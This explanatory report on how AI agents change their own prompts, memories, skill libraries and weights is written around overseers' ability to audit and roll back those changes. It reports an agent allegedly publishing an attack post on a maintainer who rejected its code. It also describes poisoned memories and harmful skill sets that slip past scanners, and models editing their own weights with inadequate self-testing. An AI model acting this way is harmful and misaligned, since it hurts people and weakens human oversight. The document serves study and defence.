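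The researchers then tested whether a correct diagnosis helps agents avoid repeating a mistake. They gave agents a past failure to learn from and placed them just before a point where a similar mistake was possible. For mistakes made in a single step, agents avoided a repeat in 48.5% of cases when the model had answered all three questions correctly, and in 37.3% otherwise. When the model had found the right steps but not the cause, the published figures imply a rate of about 21%. Some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid, which would explain part of the gap. Still, when a critique points to the right steps, an overseer shouldn't assume that its explanation is also right.

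### When wording and effect come apart

A wrong explanation can also produce a useful instruction. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces one such case in a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. The right answer is "unknown" when the clues don't determine whether a person tells the truth, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave that answer far too often. During optimisation, feedback from a second model acting as critic wrongly described one puzzle as having a full solution. The optimiser used this feedback to add a section to the prompt stating that the puzzles always have definite answers. That statement is false, but when the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, this section was the one that mattered for accuracy.

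An overseer who checked that prompt for truth would delete its most useful section, but checking only the score would leave the section in place, and the agent would then guess whenever the clues ran out. Similarly, a refund agent's prompt might say that every complaint has a clear culprit. This rule could speed up most cases but push the agent to blame someone even when no one is clearly at fault.

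Melcer and colleagues also optimised prompts on training questions with deliberately wrong answers. Across three sets of problems, they found no significant drop in accuracy compared with training on the right answers. They think the optimiser mostly picks up general habits, such as reasoning step by step or not giving up early, and rarely learns from any particular question. If so, the reasons an optimiser gives for an edit do little to explain why the edit works.

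The wording of an effective prompt may even have nothing to do with the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write prompts about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. They tested 24 prompts, kept the best five, had the model write variations on those, and repeated this for three rounds. For the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for prompts from an optimiser that could describe the task. The advantage didn't hold for every model, and on the smallest one a plain request to reason step by step did slightly better.

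The same search found prompts that steer a model towards particular answers. Some made models choose option A more often than the direct command "Always pick the first answer" did. The researchers had asked for prompts with themes of being first, but none of these prompts stated their purpose. An optimiser that keeps whatever scores highest could find such a prompt by accident. For example, a refund agent's new instructions might tell it to speak like a patient lighthouse keeper, and this might also make it approve more claims. A reviewer would see the line at once but probably approve it without guessing that effect.

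Instructions that look sensible can also fail to help. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) sorts optimisers' edits by type and links additions such as "make sure to" and "do not" to scores about 0.10 lower on maths problems. Most of that difference came from one dataset, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule against such phrases.

Scores can also stay level while behaviour changes. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports prompts that changed which evidence a model selected for a claim without improving its final verdict. Coding agents load instruction files in every session, and Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that agents followed these instructions well, but that the files didn't generally raise the share of tasks solved and increased costs by over 20%. This held whether developers or models had written the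 files. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 288 times and found no measurable effect on correctness, though the experiment couldn't rule out an effect of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. An overseer who watches only the success rate could therefore miss an instruction that agents are following in every session.

### Restoring an earlier text

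Text is easy to restore if someone kept the old version. Ren and colleagues describe changes outside the weights as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight updates. In Wang and Qi's airline experiment, the saved prompt restored the earlier behaviour, while reconstructed prompts did so only approximately. GEPA keeps every prompt it accepts, along with its parent, so an overseer can go back to any of them. A system that overwrites a single document keeps no earlier versions. After the context collapse, nobody could have rebuilt the 18,282 tokens of notes from the 122 that remained, so without a saved copy the agent would have had to learn everything again.

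Even an exact copy of an old prompt restores the old behaviour only if the model is also the same, so the prompt may stop working as before when a provider updates the model. Batorski and colleagues found that their prompts worked because of quirks of a particular model and benchmark.

Removing one instruction while keeping the rest is harder. ACE stores its context as separate entries, so deleting one is simple, and Zhang and colleagues suggest, as future work, removing private or outdated information this way. But other entries may depend on the deleted one. In Reflexion, the agent sees its earlier critiques when it writes a new one, so a false belief can carry over into new critiques and remain after the original has dropped out of the memory buffer.

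Rules can also compensate for one another. Suppose the refund agent first writes "skip the photo for cheap items" and later adds "if there is no photo, check the customer's past claims". If an overseer deletes the second rule because it slows the agent down, the first loses its safeguard. Each rule may have passed its own test and still cause problems in a combination that nobody tried. For this reason, Tayebati and colleagues test each new rule and also retest the whole set of active rules on earlier cases. This can detect only problems that arise in the cases they saved, so the same check after a deletion would be useful but incomplete.

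### How far a line of text reaches

A wrong critique in Reflexion does limited damage. The agent that wrote about a tomato wasted its retries on one task, but it did not use the critique in its other tasks. If the program clears the buffer when the task ends, it also deletes the mistake.

An instruction that the agent loads in every session also affects tasks unrelated to the one that prompted it. Huang and colleagues measured this on a set of text adventures. Agents that learned from a failure in one part of the benchmark and then played another scored lower than an agent that had learned nothing, whichever of the tested learning methods they used. They avoided some repeats of the original mistake but applied the lesson too rigidly elsewhere. Similarly, a refund agent that learns to ask for a serial number after handling a broken kettle might also ask for one when a customer returns towels.

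Tayebati and colleagues limit this reach by putting a directory of rule files in the agent's standing context instead of the text of the rules. The agent opens the files it needs, so a rule about kettles doesn't enter the context in a case about towels unless the agent looks it up. However, the agent may fail to open a rule that it should have followed.

A mistake does more harm when it is shared across tasks or models. Dixit and colleagues point to ExpeL, a successor to Reflexion that turns experience into a common library of rules. The model can entrench a rule by voting for it twice, and the rule then applies to every task. They didn't test ExpeL, but the danger follows from its design, since the votes come from the same kind of model that misdiagnosed the failure. Zhang and colleagues list sharing contexts between models as an advantage of adapting text rather than weights, but it also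 means that a bad line can spread to agents built on quite different models.

The effect of an instruction also depends on what the agent can do outside its own files. According to the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun allegedly published a blog post in February 2026 attacking a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, who had closed the agent's proposed code change. According to a copy of the maintainer's follow-up on Longterm Wiki, the anonymous operator said that the agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, and that they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The sandbox protected the operator's personal data but didn't stop the agent from publishing, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the post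 appeared.

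## Changes to memories and skill libraries

An instruction in an agent's prompt applies in every session, but most entries in its memory stay in storage, and the scaffold retrieves only the few that seem relevant to the current task. This lets the memory grow to thousands of entries without filling the context, but an overseer who has read every entry still doesn't know which ones the model will see next.

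### How an entry comes to affect a decision

A typical memory store works as a cycle. The agent writes an entry, summarises it together with others, indexes the summary, retrieves it during a later task and acts on it. It then writes new entries based on what happened.

The cycle starts when the refund agent closes a case and a model selects what to keep from the conversation. The system in *MemSkill* (2026) starts with written rules for this selection. The model merges a new detail into an existing entry if the detail corrects or extends it, and deletes an entry only if the new text clearly contradicts or replaces it. If neither is clear, it leaves the entry unchanged. This protects good memories, but it also keeps a wrong entry until a later conversation clearly contradicts it.

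Summarising an agent's memories saves space but can erase the record of where a statement came from. Suppose several customers insist that the shop always refunds items under $50, and the agent notes each time that a customer claimed this. A summary of those notes might read "the shop refunds items under $50". *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes a test of this problem called AuthMem-Bench. The test uses pairs of histories that contain the same statement, but the statement's source entitles the agent to act on it in only one history of each pair. When the system labelled each memory with what its source permitted, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs, and the agent completed permitted tasks about as often as before.

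To index an entry, the system converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts each new case in the same way and looks for the closest entries. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

s(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

Here q is the embedding of the new case and e is the embedding of a stored entry. A score near 1 means the two are very similar. The system retrieves the k entries with the highest scores, where k is small (five in Voyager, for example), and the scaffold adds them to the context.

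A single memory entry can determine an agent's answer if the system retrieves it at the right moment. In *MemMA* (2026), an agent quizzes itself on its memory and writes a new fact wherever it fails. In one test, its memory described an event but left out the names. When asked about an artist, the agent replied that its memory didn't mention one. After adding a fact with the name, it correctly answered "Matt Patterson".

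### One harmless note and a different decision

The refund agent's notes are all short and clear, and its scaffold retrieves the three that best match each case. A customer writes that a $30 kettle arrived broken, and the order history shows that this is the customer's third claim this year. The table gives invented similarity scores for the four closest notes. The agent wrote one of these notes on Thursday, after another customer asked about delivery times.

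| Note | Similarity to the case | Retrieved on Monday | Retrieved on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles from this supplier often crack in transit. | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement kettles take two days to arrive. | 0.82 | Not yet written | Yes |
| Broken items under $50 need no photo. | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| A third claim within a year goes to a member of staff. | 0.79 | Yes | No |

The agent would have passed this claim to a member of staff on Monday, but on Friday it pays at once, because the note about delivery times has pushed the note about third claims out of the top three. Nobody edited the note about third claims, and anyone who opens the memory can still read it. An overseer who checked the note about delivery times before it went in on Thursday would have approved it, since it is true and unrelated to refunds.

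Deleting a note can have the same kind of side effect, because the next-ranked note takes its place. The customer's wording can also change which notes the agent retrieves, since "My kettle is cracked" and "faulty item, please advise" produce different embeddings.

An agent that retrieves five notes at a time from a memory of 5,000 has about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ possible selections. Most will never occur, since notes on the same subject tend to come up together, but an overseer can test only a tiny fraction of those that might. Reviewing each note separately isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues describe a study called EvoBreak, in which experiences that were harmless individually weakened an agent's safety limits when it used them together.

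An overseer can still learn a lot after the agent has acted. If the scaffold logs which notes it retrieved for each action, the overseer can trace a bad refund to five notes instead of 5,000, and rerunning the case without each of them can show which one mattered. A rule that must always apply, such as the check on third claims, belongs in the instructions that the agent loads every time or, better, in code that holds the payment back, rather than in a searchable memory.

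### How Voyager builds a skill library

Agents can store procedures in the same way as facts. The best-known early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. Voyager controls its character by writing short programs, and its weights never change.

Each round starts with GPT-4 proposing a new task that isn't too hard, such as making a stone shovel. It bases the proposal on a description of the character's possessions, surroundings and health, and on lists of the tasks the character has completed and failed. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, drafts a general suggestion for how to do the task. The system combines this suggestion with feedback from the game and uses the result to retrieve the five most relevant skills from the library. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, with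 those skills and the game's basic commands in its context. Its instructions are to write generic code, because later programs will reuse it.

Voyager runs the program and collects two kinds of feedback. The game reports what is missing, such as two more sticks for a shovel, and the code interpreter reports errors. When one program tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe in response to the error. After each run, a separate call to GPT-4 checks the character's state to see whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to do differently. Wang and colleagues call this self-verification. If the program still fails after four rounds, Voyager moves on to another task and may return to this one later.

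When a program passes the self-verification step, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it. The system stores the program in the library, indexed by the description's embedding. New programs can then call the stored program, so a program for a complicated job can consist mostly of calls to simpler ones.

Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting. That was 3.3 times as many as earlier methods found, according to the 2023 paper, or 3.1 times as many, according to the journal version, Wang et al. (2024). Voyager was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, but it did so in only one of three runs.

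Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. The number of items the agent discovered fell by 93% when tasks came in random order and by 73% without self-verification. Without the skill library, the agent began well but levelled off later. It reached stone tools in about nine rounds, compared with 11 for the full system, but that difference is too small to mean much in three runs. It took 29 rounds to reach iron tools, compared with 21 for the full system.

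The library helped more clearly when the researchers put the agent into a new world with four unfamiliar tasks. The full system solved each task in 18 to 21 rounds on average, while the version without the library took 26 to 36 and failed one of its 12 attempts. AutoGPT, an earlier agent program, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four when the researchers gave it Voyager's library. A skill library can therefore help an agent that didn't write it, and mistakes in the library could harm that agent too.

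Voyager stores a skill when a language model judges that one attempt has succeeded. The model sometimes rejected good programs, for example when it failed to recognise that a spider's string in the inventory meant that the character had beaten the spider. If it mistook a failure for a success, Voyager would store a bad program, and later programs would call it. The model also checks only whether the character completed the task, not what else the program did along the way. Voyager has no step for removing a skill that turns out to be faulty.

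### Skills that agents write and share in 2026

Agents that people use for everyday work now write skills too. Hermes, an open-source personal assistant, gathered 140,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within three months of its release. According to Lin and colleagues, a second agent inside Hermes regularly reviews recent conversations and turns what it learns into Python files that Hermes can run later. Another component, the Curator, merges skills from several agents and passes on the approved ones. It checks whether a skill is well formed, but not whether it is safe. Hermes also doesn't record where these shared skills came from or keep earlier versions to restore.

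Many skills today are written instructions rather than programs. A model reads them when it needs them, so an agent can revise a skill as easily as a note. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) examined models that kept rewriting skills without learning whether the changes helped. The skills drifted towards what the same model would have written from scratch, and three independent series of rewrites followed nearly the same path. After 30 rounds, agents running on either of two models did worse with the rewritten skills, whichever model had rewritten them.

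A further experiment suggests why. The researchers deleted from the original skills either the items the model would not have come up with by itself or a similar amount of other text. Removing the unfamiliar items lowered the pass rate by 4.6 percentage points, while removing the other text raised it by 0.6 points. The most useful parts of a skill were therefore the details the model didn't already know, and repeated rewriting tends to lose these. For the refund agent, one such detail might be that a supplier writes the day before the month on its invoices. The rewritten skill would still read well, so an overseer would have to compare it with an older version to notice what was missing.

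### A remembered sentence and a stored program

The same content has different effects depending on where an agent keeps it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about choosing the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. On a web page, this is an unverified claim. If the agent saves it as a preference, it influences later answers to that user. In a skill, it becomes a rule for making decisions, and in a template for calling a shopping tool, it may determine what the agent buys.

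A stored program is in some ways easier to inspect than a written note. Suppose the refund agent saves a function that calculates partial refunds. An overseer can run it on a hundred old orders and compare the results with what the shop paid. A scanner can search the code for commands that send money or contact other computers. Neither method works on the note "be flexible with regular customers", because it has no effect until a model reads it together with a particular case.

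However, a model may ignore a note, whereas a program can act without a model considering it first. Lin and colleagues draw this distinction between the two assistants they studied. OpenClaw stores what it learns from conversations as data that can bias later answers but can't run, while Hermes writes skills that can run.

Programs also call one another. If five of the refund agent's skills use the function for partial refunds, an edit that introduces an error into it changes what all five do, although their own code stays the same. An overseer who reviews only the files that changed will see one small edit. To judge its effect, they need to find everything that calls the function and test those skills again.

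Scanners that check one file at a time can also miss skills that are harmful only in combination. Chen and colleagues describe ColluSkill, a study that tested 200 such sets of three skills. On average, 96% of the sets got past the six scanners tested. The researchers had refined the sets using feedback from those scanners, so the figure doesn't show how well scanners would detect attacks that weren't refined against them. When one scanner had access to all the skills already installed, the share of attacks it missed fell from 69% to 22.5%, and it still passed nearly all harmless combinations. Scanners therefore need to check a new skill together with the skills already installed.

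### When an entry has descendants

Suppose that on Monday the refund agent writes the faulty note "photos of cheap items are not worth waiting for". On Tuesday it summarises the week's lessons and writes that small claims need no evidence. On Wednesday it uses the summary to write a skill that approves claims under $50. On Thursday an agent at a sister shop copies the skill. On Friday an overseer finds and deletes Monday's note, but the summary and both copies of the skill remain.

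Deleting the note doesn't change the summary, the skill or the sister shop's copy of the skill. The summary still says that small claims need no evidence, and both copies of the skill still approve them. None of these refers to the deleted note, and the word "photo" may not appear in any of them, so searching for it might not find them. To undo the note's effects, the overseer has to rebuild the summary without the note, rewrite or remove the skill, check whatever calls the skill, and ask the sister shop to do the same. Rolling back the agent's whole state to Sunday's copy would remove the note, the summary and the skill, but not the sister shop's copy. Memories can also outlast a rollback of the prompt or end up in training data.

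Some systems don't fully delete even the original. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deleting a memory from forgetting it. Forgetting only makes the system less likely to retrieve the memory or reduces its detail. The survey describes one system, Kumiho, that keeps every old version of a memory but leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. This helps an overseer who wants to restore or audit an entry, but not a customer who has asked the shop to erase personal data. According to the survey, a statement in a user's profile may also stay active after the conversation it came from is gone.

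Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measured how often this happens. They took records of agents using tools and long-term memories, then deleted or corrected some of the sources, or changed some of the tools, that stored items depended on. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available for use. In each test, at least 92% of the agents' later actions still relied on invalid information.

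Their own method needs a record of what each item was made from. Starting from the faulty entries F, the system follows these links to find everything that descends from them, a set the paper calls C(F). It withdraws the whole set before trying to repair any of it, so that no agent uses a faulty item in the meantime. Then it chooses which descendants to rebuild from the sources that remain valid:

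maximise Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds item i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the value of having the item back, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost counts against value. The condition prevents the system from rebuilding an item without the things it depends on.

Zhao and colleagues mostly use λ = 0.3. Suppose the refund agent's summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 5, and the skill made from it has a value of 3 and a cost of 2. Rebuilding the summary alone scores 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, so it isn't worth doing. The skill scores 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4, but it depends on the summary. Together they score 1.9, so the system rebuilds both. It puts each new version back into use only if that version passes a set of checks.

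When the record of links is complete, the method by design removes every invalid item from use after a withdrawal, but much of the lost material does not come back. After deletions, the system restored 22.4% of the items it could try to rebuild in the tool-use tests and 5.1% in the memory tests, where many items couldn't exist without the deleted source. An overseer who thoroughly removes one bad entry may therefore also lose a lot of material derived from it.

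The guarantee also depends heavily on how complete the record of links is, because a missing link hides every item that comes after it. With 1% of the links removed at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did. These figures are about what one would expect if each item depended on a chain of 19 links. With 1% of links missing, the chance that such a chain is broken is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%.

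It is hard to record which notes a summary depends on when a language model writes the summary. The system can log that the model read 200 notes first, but not which of them shaped a particular sentence. If the system links the summary to all 200, correcting any one note withdraws the summary and everything made from it. If it links only the notes that seem important, it will miss some that influenced the summary.

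Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing descendants. They graded 12 groups of evaluations on which stages of a stored item's life each group tests. Eleven groups directly test whether stored material takes effect later. None directly tests whether a system can restore an earlier state or whether deleting an item removes its influence, although two groups partly cover restoration and two partly cover deletion. The grades apply only to selected studies, but they are consistent with *Always-On Agents*, which rarely found any rollback mechanism.

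Existing results suggest that descendants of harmful records or skills can keep causing harm after the originals are deleted. In SkillJack, one of the studies in the survey, 80% of attacks that worked through a learned skill still succeeded after the researchers deleted the records from which the agent had learned it. In EVOMAL, another of the studies, researchers put eight harmful skills into the agents' library, and the agents imitated them. The researchers then removed the originals and let the agents continue. By the fifth round, agents running on Qwen3 were saving new versions of the harmful pattern in 68% of tasks. With two other models, the problem disappeared as soon as the originals were removed.

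A test run right after a deletion can therefore miss problems that return later. Chen and colleagues recommend letting the agent keep learning for a fixed number of updates and then repeating the tests. They also advise overseers to isolate a bad entry and trace anything derived from it before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed for the trace.

### Private, shared and public stores

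A faulty note in one agent's private memory can affect other agents once that agent decides to share it. In their work on a system called MAPLE-Guard, Chen and colleagues describe a harmful private memory that entered a shared store and influenced agents that had never encountered its source. The agents didn't need to send each other suspicious messages, so someone monitoring only their conversations would have missed it.

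MAPLE-Guard checks a memory when an agent writes or retrieves it, when it moves from a private to a shared store, and when another agent reuses it. In two sets of tests, these checks cut the success rate of attacks from 38.2% to 0.9% and from 34.7% to 0.2%. The checks stop harmful memories from spreading further but don't repair anything that agents have already made from those memories.

A company that runs a shared store can at least find out which of its agents read an entry, and it has the authority to correct them all. Nobody has that authority over all the agents that use a public library. The publisher of a faulty skill can withdraw it, but people may already have installed it on their own machines, and their agents may have saved modified versions under other names. Public libraries also accept skills from strangers, so anyone who installs a skill has to rely on the library's checks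 or check it themselves.

Lin and colleagues tested such checks in their comparison of OpenClaw and Hermes, using versions from June 2026. They ran 40 harmful test cases three times each. Hermes uses a scanner to check skills that a user installs from a hub, but by default it doesn't scan skills it writes itself after reviewing its conversations. When Hermes wrote the skills, all 40 cases led to a harmful skill being saved. When the skills were installed from a hub, the scanner stopped one of the 40. It flagged three others in one run out of three, but those harmful skills still got through.

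The researchers call this a persistence rate of 100%, but they measured whether Hermes saved the material, not how long it stayed. Saved skills don't expire, so they would stay until someone found and removed them. Adding the existing scanner to the automatic route would have helped little, because it missed nearly everything on the route it did cover.

OpenClaw saved none of the 40, because it queues proposed skills for the user's approval. Lin and colleagues count this as blocking every attack. The queue did prevent automatic saving, but the experiment didn't test whether a user would refuse all 40. Some of the harmful skills looked like ordinary utilities, and a busy user with a long queue might well approve one. The queue also covers only new skills, not the agent's edits to its SOUL.md file.

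## How a model changes its own weights

Notes and skills are files, so an overseer can delete one without changing the model. Training changes the model, and whatever the model learns can affect any task without the scaffold having to retrieve it.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, and even a small model has billions of them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. For each example, a program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to make those tokens more likely, and moves the weight slightly that way. This is called a gradient step, and most training consists of repeating it. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and an epoch is one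 pass through the examples.

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its refund agent on the sentence "Brightwell kettles have a three-year warranty". The model becomes more likely to write "three-year" after "Brightwell kettles have a". Fine-tuning does this by changing many weights slightly, and the same weights also help the model answer questions about toasters and couriers.

Adjusting every weight is expensive, so developers often train an adapter instead. The usual kind, called LoRA, keeps each large table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two narrow tables:

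W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the adapter has only 262,144 numbers to train, or 1.6% as many. A developer can store B and A in a separate file and detach them later, or merge them into the model by overwriting W with W′.

### SEAL's two loops

People usually choose the examples used to fine-tune a model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had the model write them. They call this text a self-edit and their method SEAL.

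The inner loop tries out one self-edit. The model reads a passage C and writes a self-edit SE. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on it, which changes the weights from θ to θ′. The copy then takes a test τ, such as a set of questions about the passage, without seeing the passage. The outer loop trains the original model to write more self-edits like those that helped. Its objective is to minimise

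L(θ) = −E₍C,τ₎ E₍SE₎ [ r(SE, τ, θ) ]

Each E stands for an average, the first over passages with their tests and the second over the self-edits the model might write. Because of the minus sign, minimising L means maximising the average reward r, which has two values:

- r = 1 if training on SE improves the model's performance on τ.
- r = 0 otherwise.

The reward depends on the model's current weights, θ, because a self-edit may help a model that lacks a fact but do nothing for one that already knows it. SEAL therefore scores self-edits with the current model and doesn't reuse old scores. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two standard reinforcement-learning methods, but training was unstable, so they settled on a simpler one. It samples several self-edits, throws away those with no reward and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

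As an invented example, take this passage: "Brightwell kettles sold since 1 March have a three-year warranty. Earlier ones have two years. The warranty covers the heating element but not the lid." When prompted to list implications, the model writes:

- A Brightwell kettle sold in April has a three-year warranty.
- A Brightwell kettle sold in February has a two-year warranty.
- The warranty does not pay for a broken lid.

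Suppose the original model answers one of four questions about the passage correctly, and a copy trained on this list answers three correctly. The list gets a reward of 1. Another self-edit contains only the statement that warranties differ between kettles. The copy trained on it still answers only one question correctly, so that self-edit gets a reward of 0. The outer loop then fine-tunes the original model on the first list as an example of a good self-edit.

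SEAL discards the trained copies after each test, so the model mainly learns to write better self-edits from the outer loop. To learn the warranty terms permanently, it would have to apply a self-edit and keep the updated weights. The reward also depends only on the copy's answers to the test questions. If the list had included "all Brightwell products have a three-year warranty", which the passage doesn't support, the copy could still have earned the reward as long as no question was about toasters.

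### What SEAL achieved

The first experiment used SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, could understand the passages but could not reliably answer the questions without them. In each of the outer loop's two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained three copies of the model on each self-edit, or 750 copies per round. They kept only the best self-edit for each passage, a stricter rule than the binary reward. They then tested the model on 974 questions about 200 other passages, training it either on one passage at a time or on all 200 together.

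| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before reinforcement | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's implications, after reinforcement | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The main result is the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Having the model write implications added 6.2 percentage points, and the reinforcement stage added another 7.3. In the first column, the trained model's implications beat GPT-4.1's by about seven questions, too few to show that one source is better.

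The researchers' choice of prompt made an even larger difference. When they asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4% before reinforcement and 55.6% after two rounds. Reinforcement raised the score for all five prompts they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points.

The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In its self-edit, the model chose which variations of the example grids, such as rotated or flipped versions, to add to the training data. It also set the learning rate and the number of epochs, and chose whether to train on the whole text or only on the answers.

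The researchers chose 11 training puzzles and eight test puzzles that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, could solve after fine-tuning with the best settings people had found. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. Before the reinforcement stage, 20% of the model's self-edits led to the right answer. After that stage, the model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to the right answer.

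The 72.5% figure is the share of self-edits that succeeded, not the share of puzzles solved. Because the puzzles were selected, it doesn't show how well SEAL would do on ARC as a whole. The human settings solved all eight puzzles, so the model was still learning to match settings that already existed.

### Forgetting after successive updates

Most of these tests started each self-edit from a fresh copy of the model, but an agent that learns on the job would add each update to the last. Zweiger and colleagues tested this case by giving the model eight passages in turn, keeping every update, and retesting it on all the earlier passages after each update. Its accuracy on them fell gradually as the updates accumulated, though it never collapsed completely.

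SEAL's reward took no account of earlier passages, so such a method could do better than this result. The researchers suggest penalising self-edits that harm earlier learning. But eight updates is also a short sequence. The refund agent would make that many in eight days if it learned one new policy a day.

Researchers have known since 1989 that new training can overwrite what a neural network's weights learned earlier, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). When a new note pushes an old one out of the search results, the old text is still stored and can be found, but when training overwrites a fact in the weights, nothing shows where it was.

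*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that training on self-generated data always causes forgetting. It defines forgetting to include any change in a model's predictions that results from training on its own outputs. The paper calls this explanation "tautological", and it doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. SEAL is not a pure case of training on self-generated data, because its self-edits draw on passages that the model did not write.

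### Giving the model more control

In SEAL's passage experiment, the model controls only the training text. People write the prompt used to generate it, tune the training settings and supply the questions. A fixed program does the fine-tuning. In the puzzle experiment, the model also picks some settings. Later work has given models control over more of the process.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model design the self-edit as well as write it. Qwen3-8B first wrote a plan with settings, such as the learning rate, and an instruction for turning any passage into training text. It then followed the plan for each passage. In one version, it also received the two best and two worst earlier plans with their scores. The fine-tuning procedure and the questions stayed fixed.

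None of the model's plans beat the best human-written prompt, which scored 50.3% on 200 passages. Without the record of earlier plans, the model never scored above 28.7%. It increasingly used metaphors and paradoxes, such as comparing an idea in the passage to a gear in a machine. With the record, it began at 4.4% because it chose a learning rate so high that training badly damaged the copy. It avoided this mistake in later rounds and reached 45.1%, then fell to 36.5%.

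Even the 45.1% result depended heavily on human work. The researchers had put two successful human-written prompts at the top of the record, and nothing the model wrote ever displaced them. Its best plan was close to a mixture of the two. The model's plans also grew more alike, and by the end, those it proposed in a single round had an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical.

Repeated training on self-written text also lowered the score of the best human-written prompt, from 50.3% to 40.7% over four rounds. In SEAL, the same prompt's score had risen with reinforcement. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training text, and they suspect that the model learned to write shorter, safer rewrites that dropped facts. They also used a different model and grader from SEAL, so the cause is uncertain. If they are right, an agent that trains on its own summaries should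 keep some of the source material in its training text.

In all these experiments, a training program still calculates the new weights. Two papers from November 2026 hand that step to the model as well. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, describe a system called SELFWRITE, in which a model writes a program that edits its weights directly. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, first answers 500 maths problems four times each. It can then examine its answers, its weights and the activity in its layers. A typical edit compares a layer's average activity on wrong and right answers, and weakens whatever distinguishes the wrong ones:

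W′ = W − α d dᵀW

Here d is the direction from the average for right answers to the average for wrong ones, scaled to length 1. α is the share of the layer's output along d to remove, so an α of 0.5 halves that output.

In each round, the model produces eight edits to its weights, each in a separate session. A fixed program rejects edits that are too large and tests the rest on 500 hidden problems. It merges the edit with the largest gain, and the edited model writes the next round of edits. Over five rounds, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The program chose each edit by its score on those problems, so luck probably inflates the gain. One accepted edit gained 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. On 500 other problems not used to select edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. That is only 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, and Zhang and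 Li give no margin of error.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, found a larger effect. Their 27-billion-parameter model often failed maths problems because it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In one answer, it wrote the same sentence 549 times. In its best session, the model added 0.5 to one small group of weights in every layer of a certain type. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fewer of its answers reached the length limit, so the edit may have helped the model finish its answers more than it improved its reasoning.

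Before submission, a program tested each edit on problems reserved for testing, but the model decided whether to submit it. It withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions. Smaller models in the same family judged their edits less well. The 9-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't reveal any loss. The 4-billion-parameter model also damaged itself, but it withdrew its edits at the end. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every new version before anyone uses it.

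The table shows how the model's share of the process grows.

| System | What the model chooses | What stays outside its control | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL on passages | Training text | Prompt, settings, fine-tuning, questions | A better way of writing self-edits |
| SEAL on puzzles | Variations of the examples, some settings | List of options, fine-tuning, correct answers | A better way of choosing settings |
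| Cheong and colleagues' search | Instruction, training text, settings | Fine-tuning, questions | A better way of writing plans and self-edits |
| SELFWRITE | The change to the weights | Size limits, hidden problems, rule for accepting edits | The edited weights |
| Fan and colleagues' sessions | The change to the weights and whether to submit it | Permitted tools, a test on reserved problems | The latest edit submitted |

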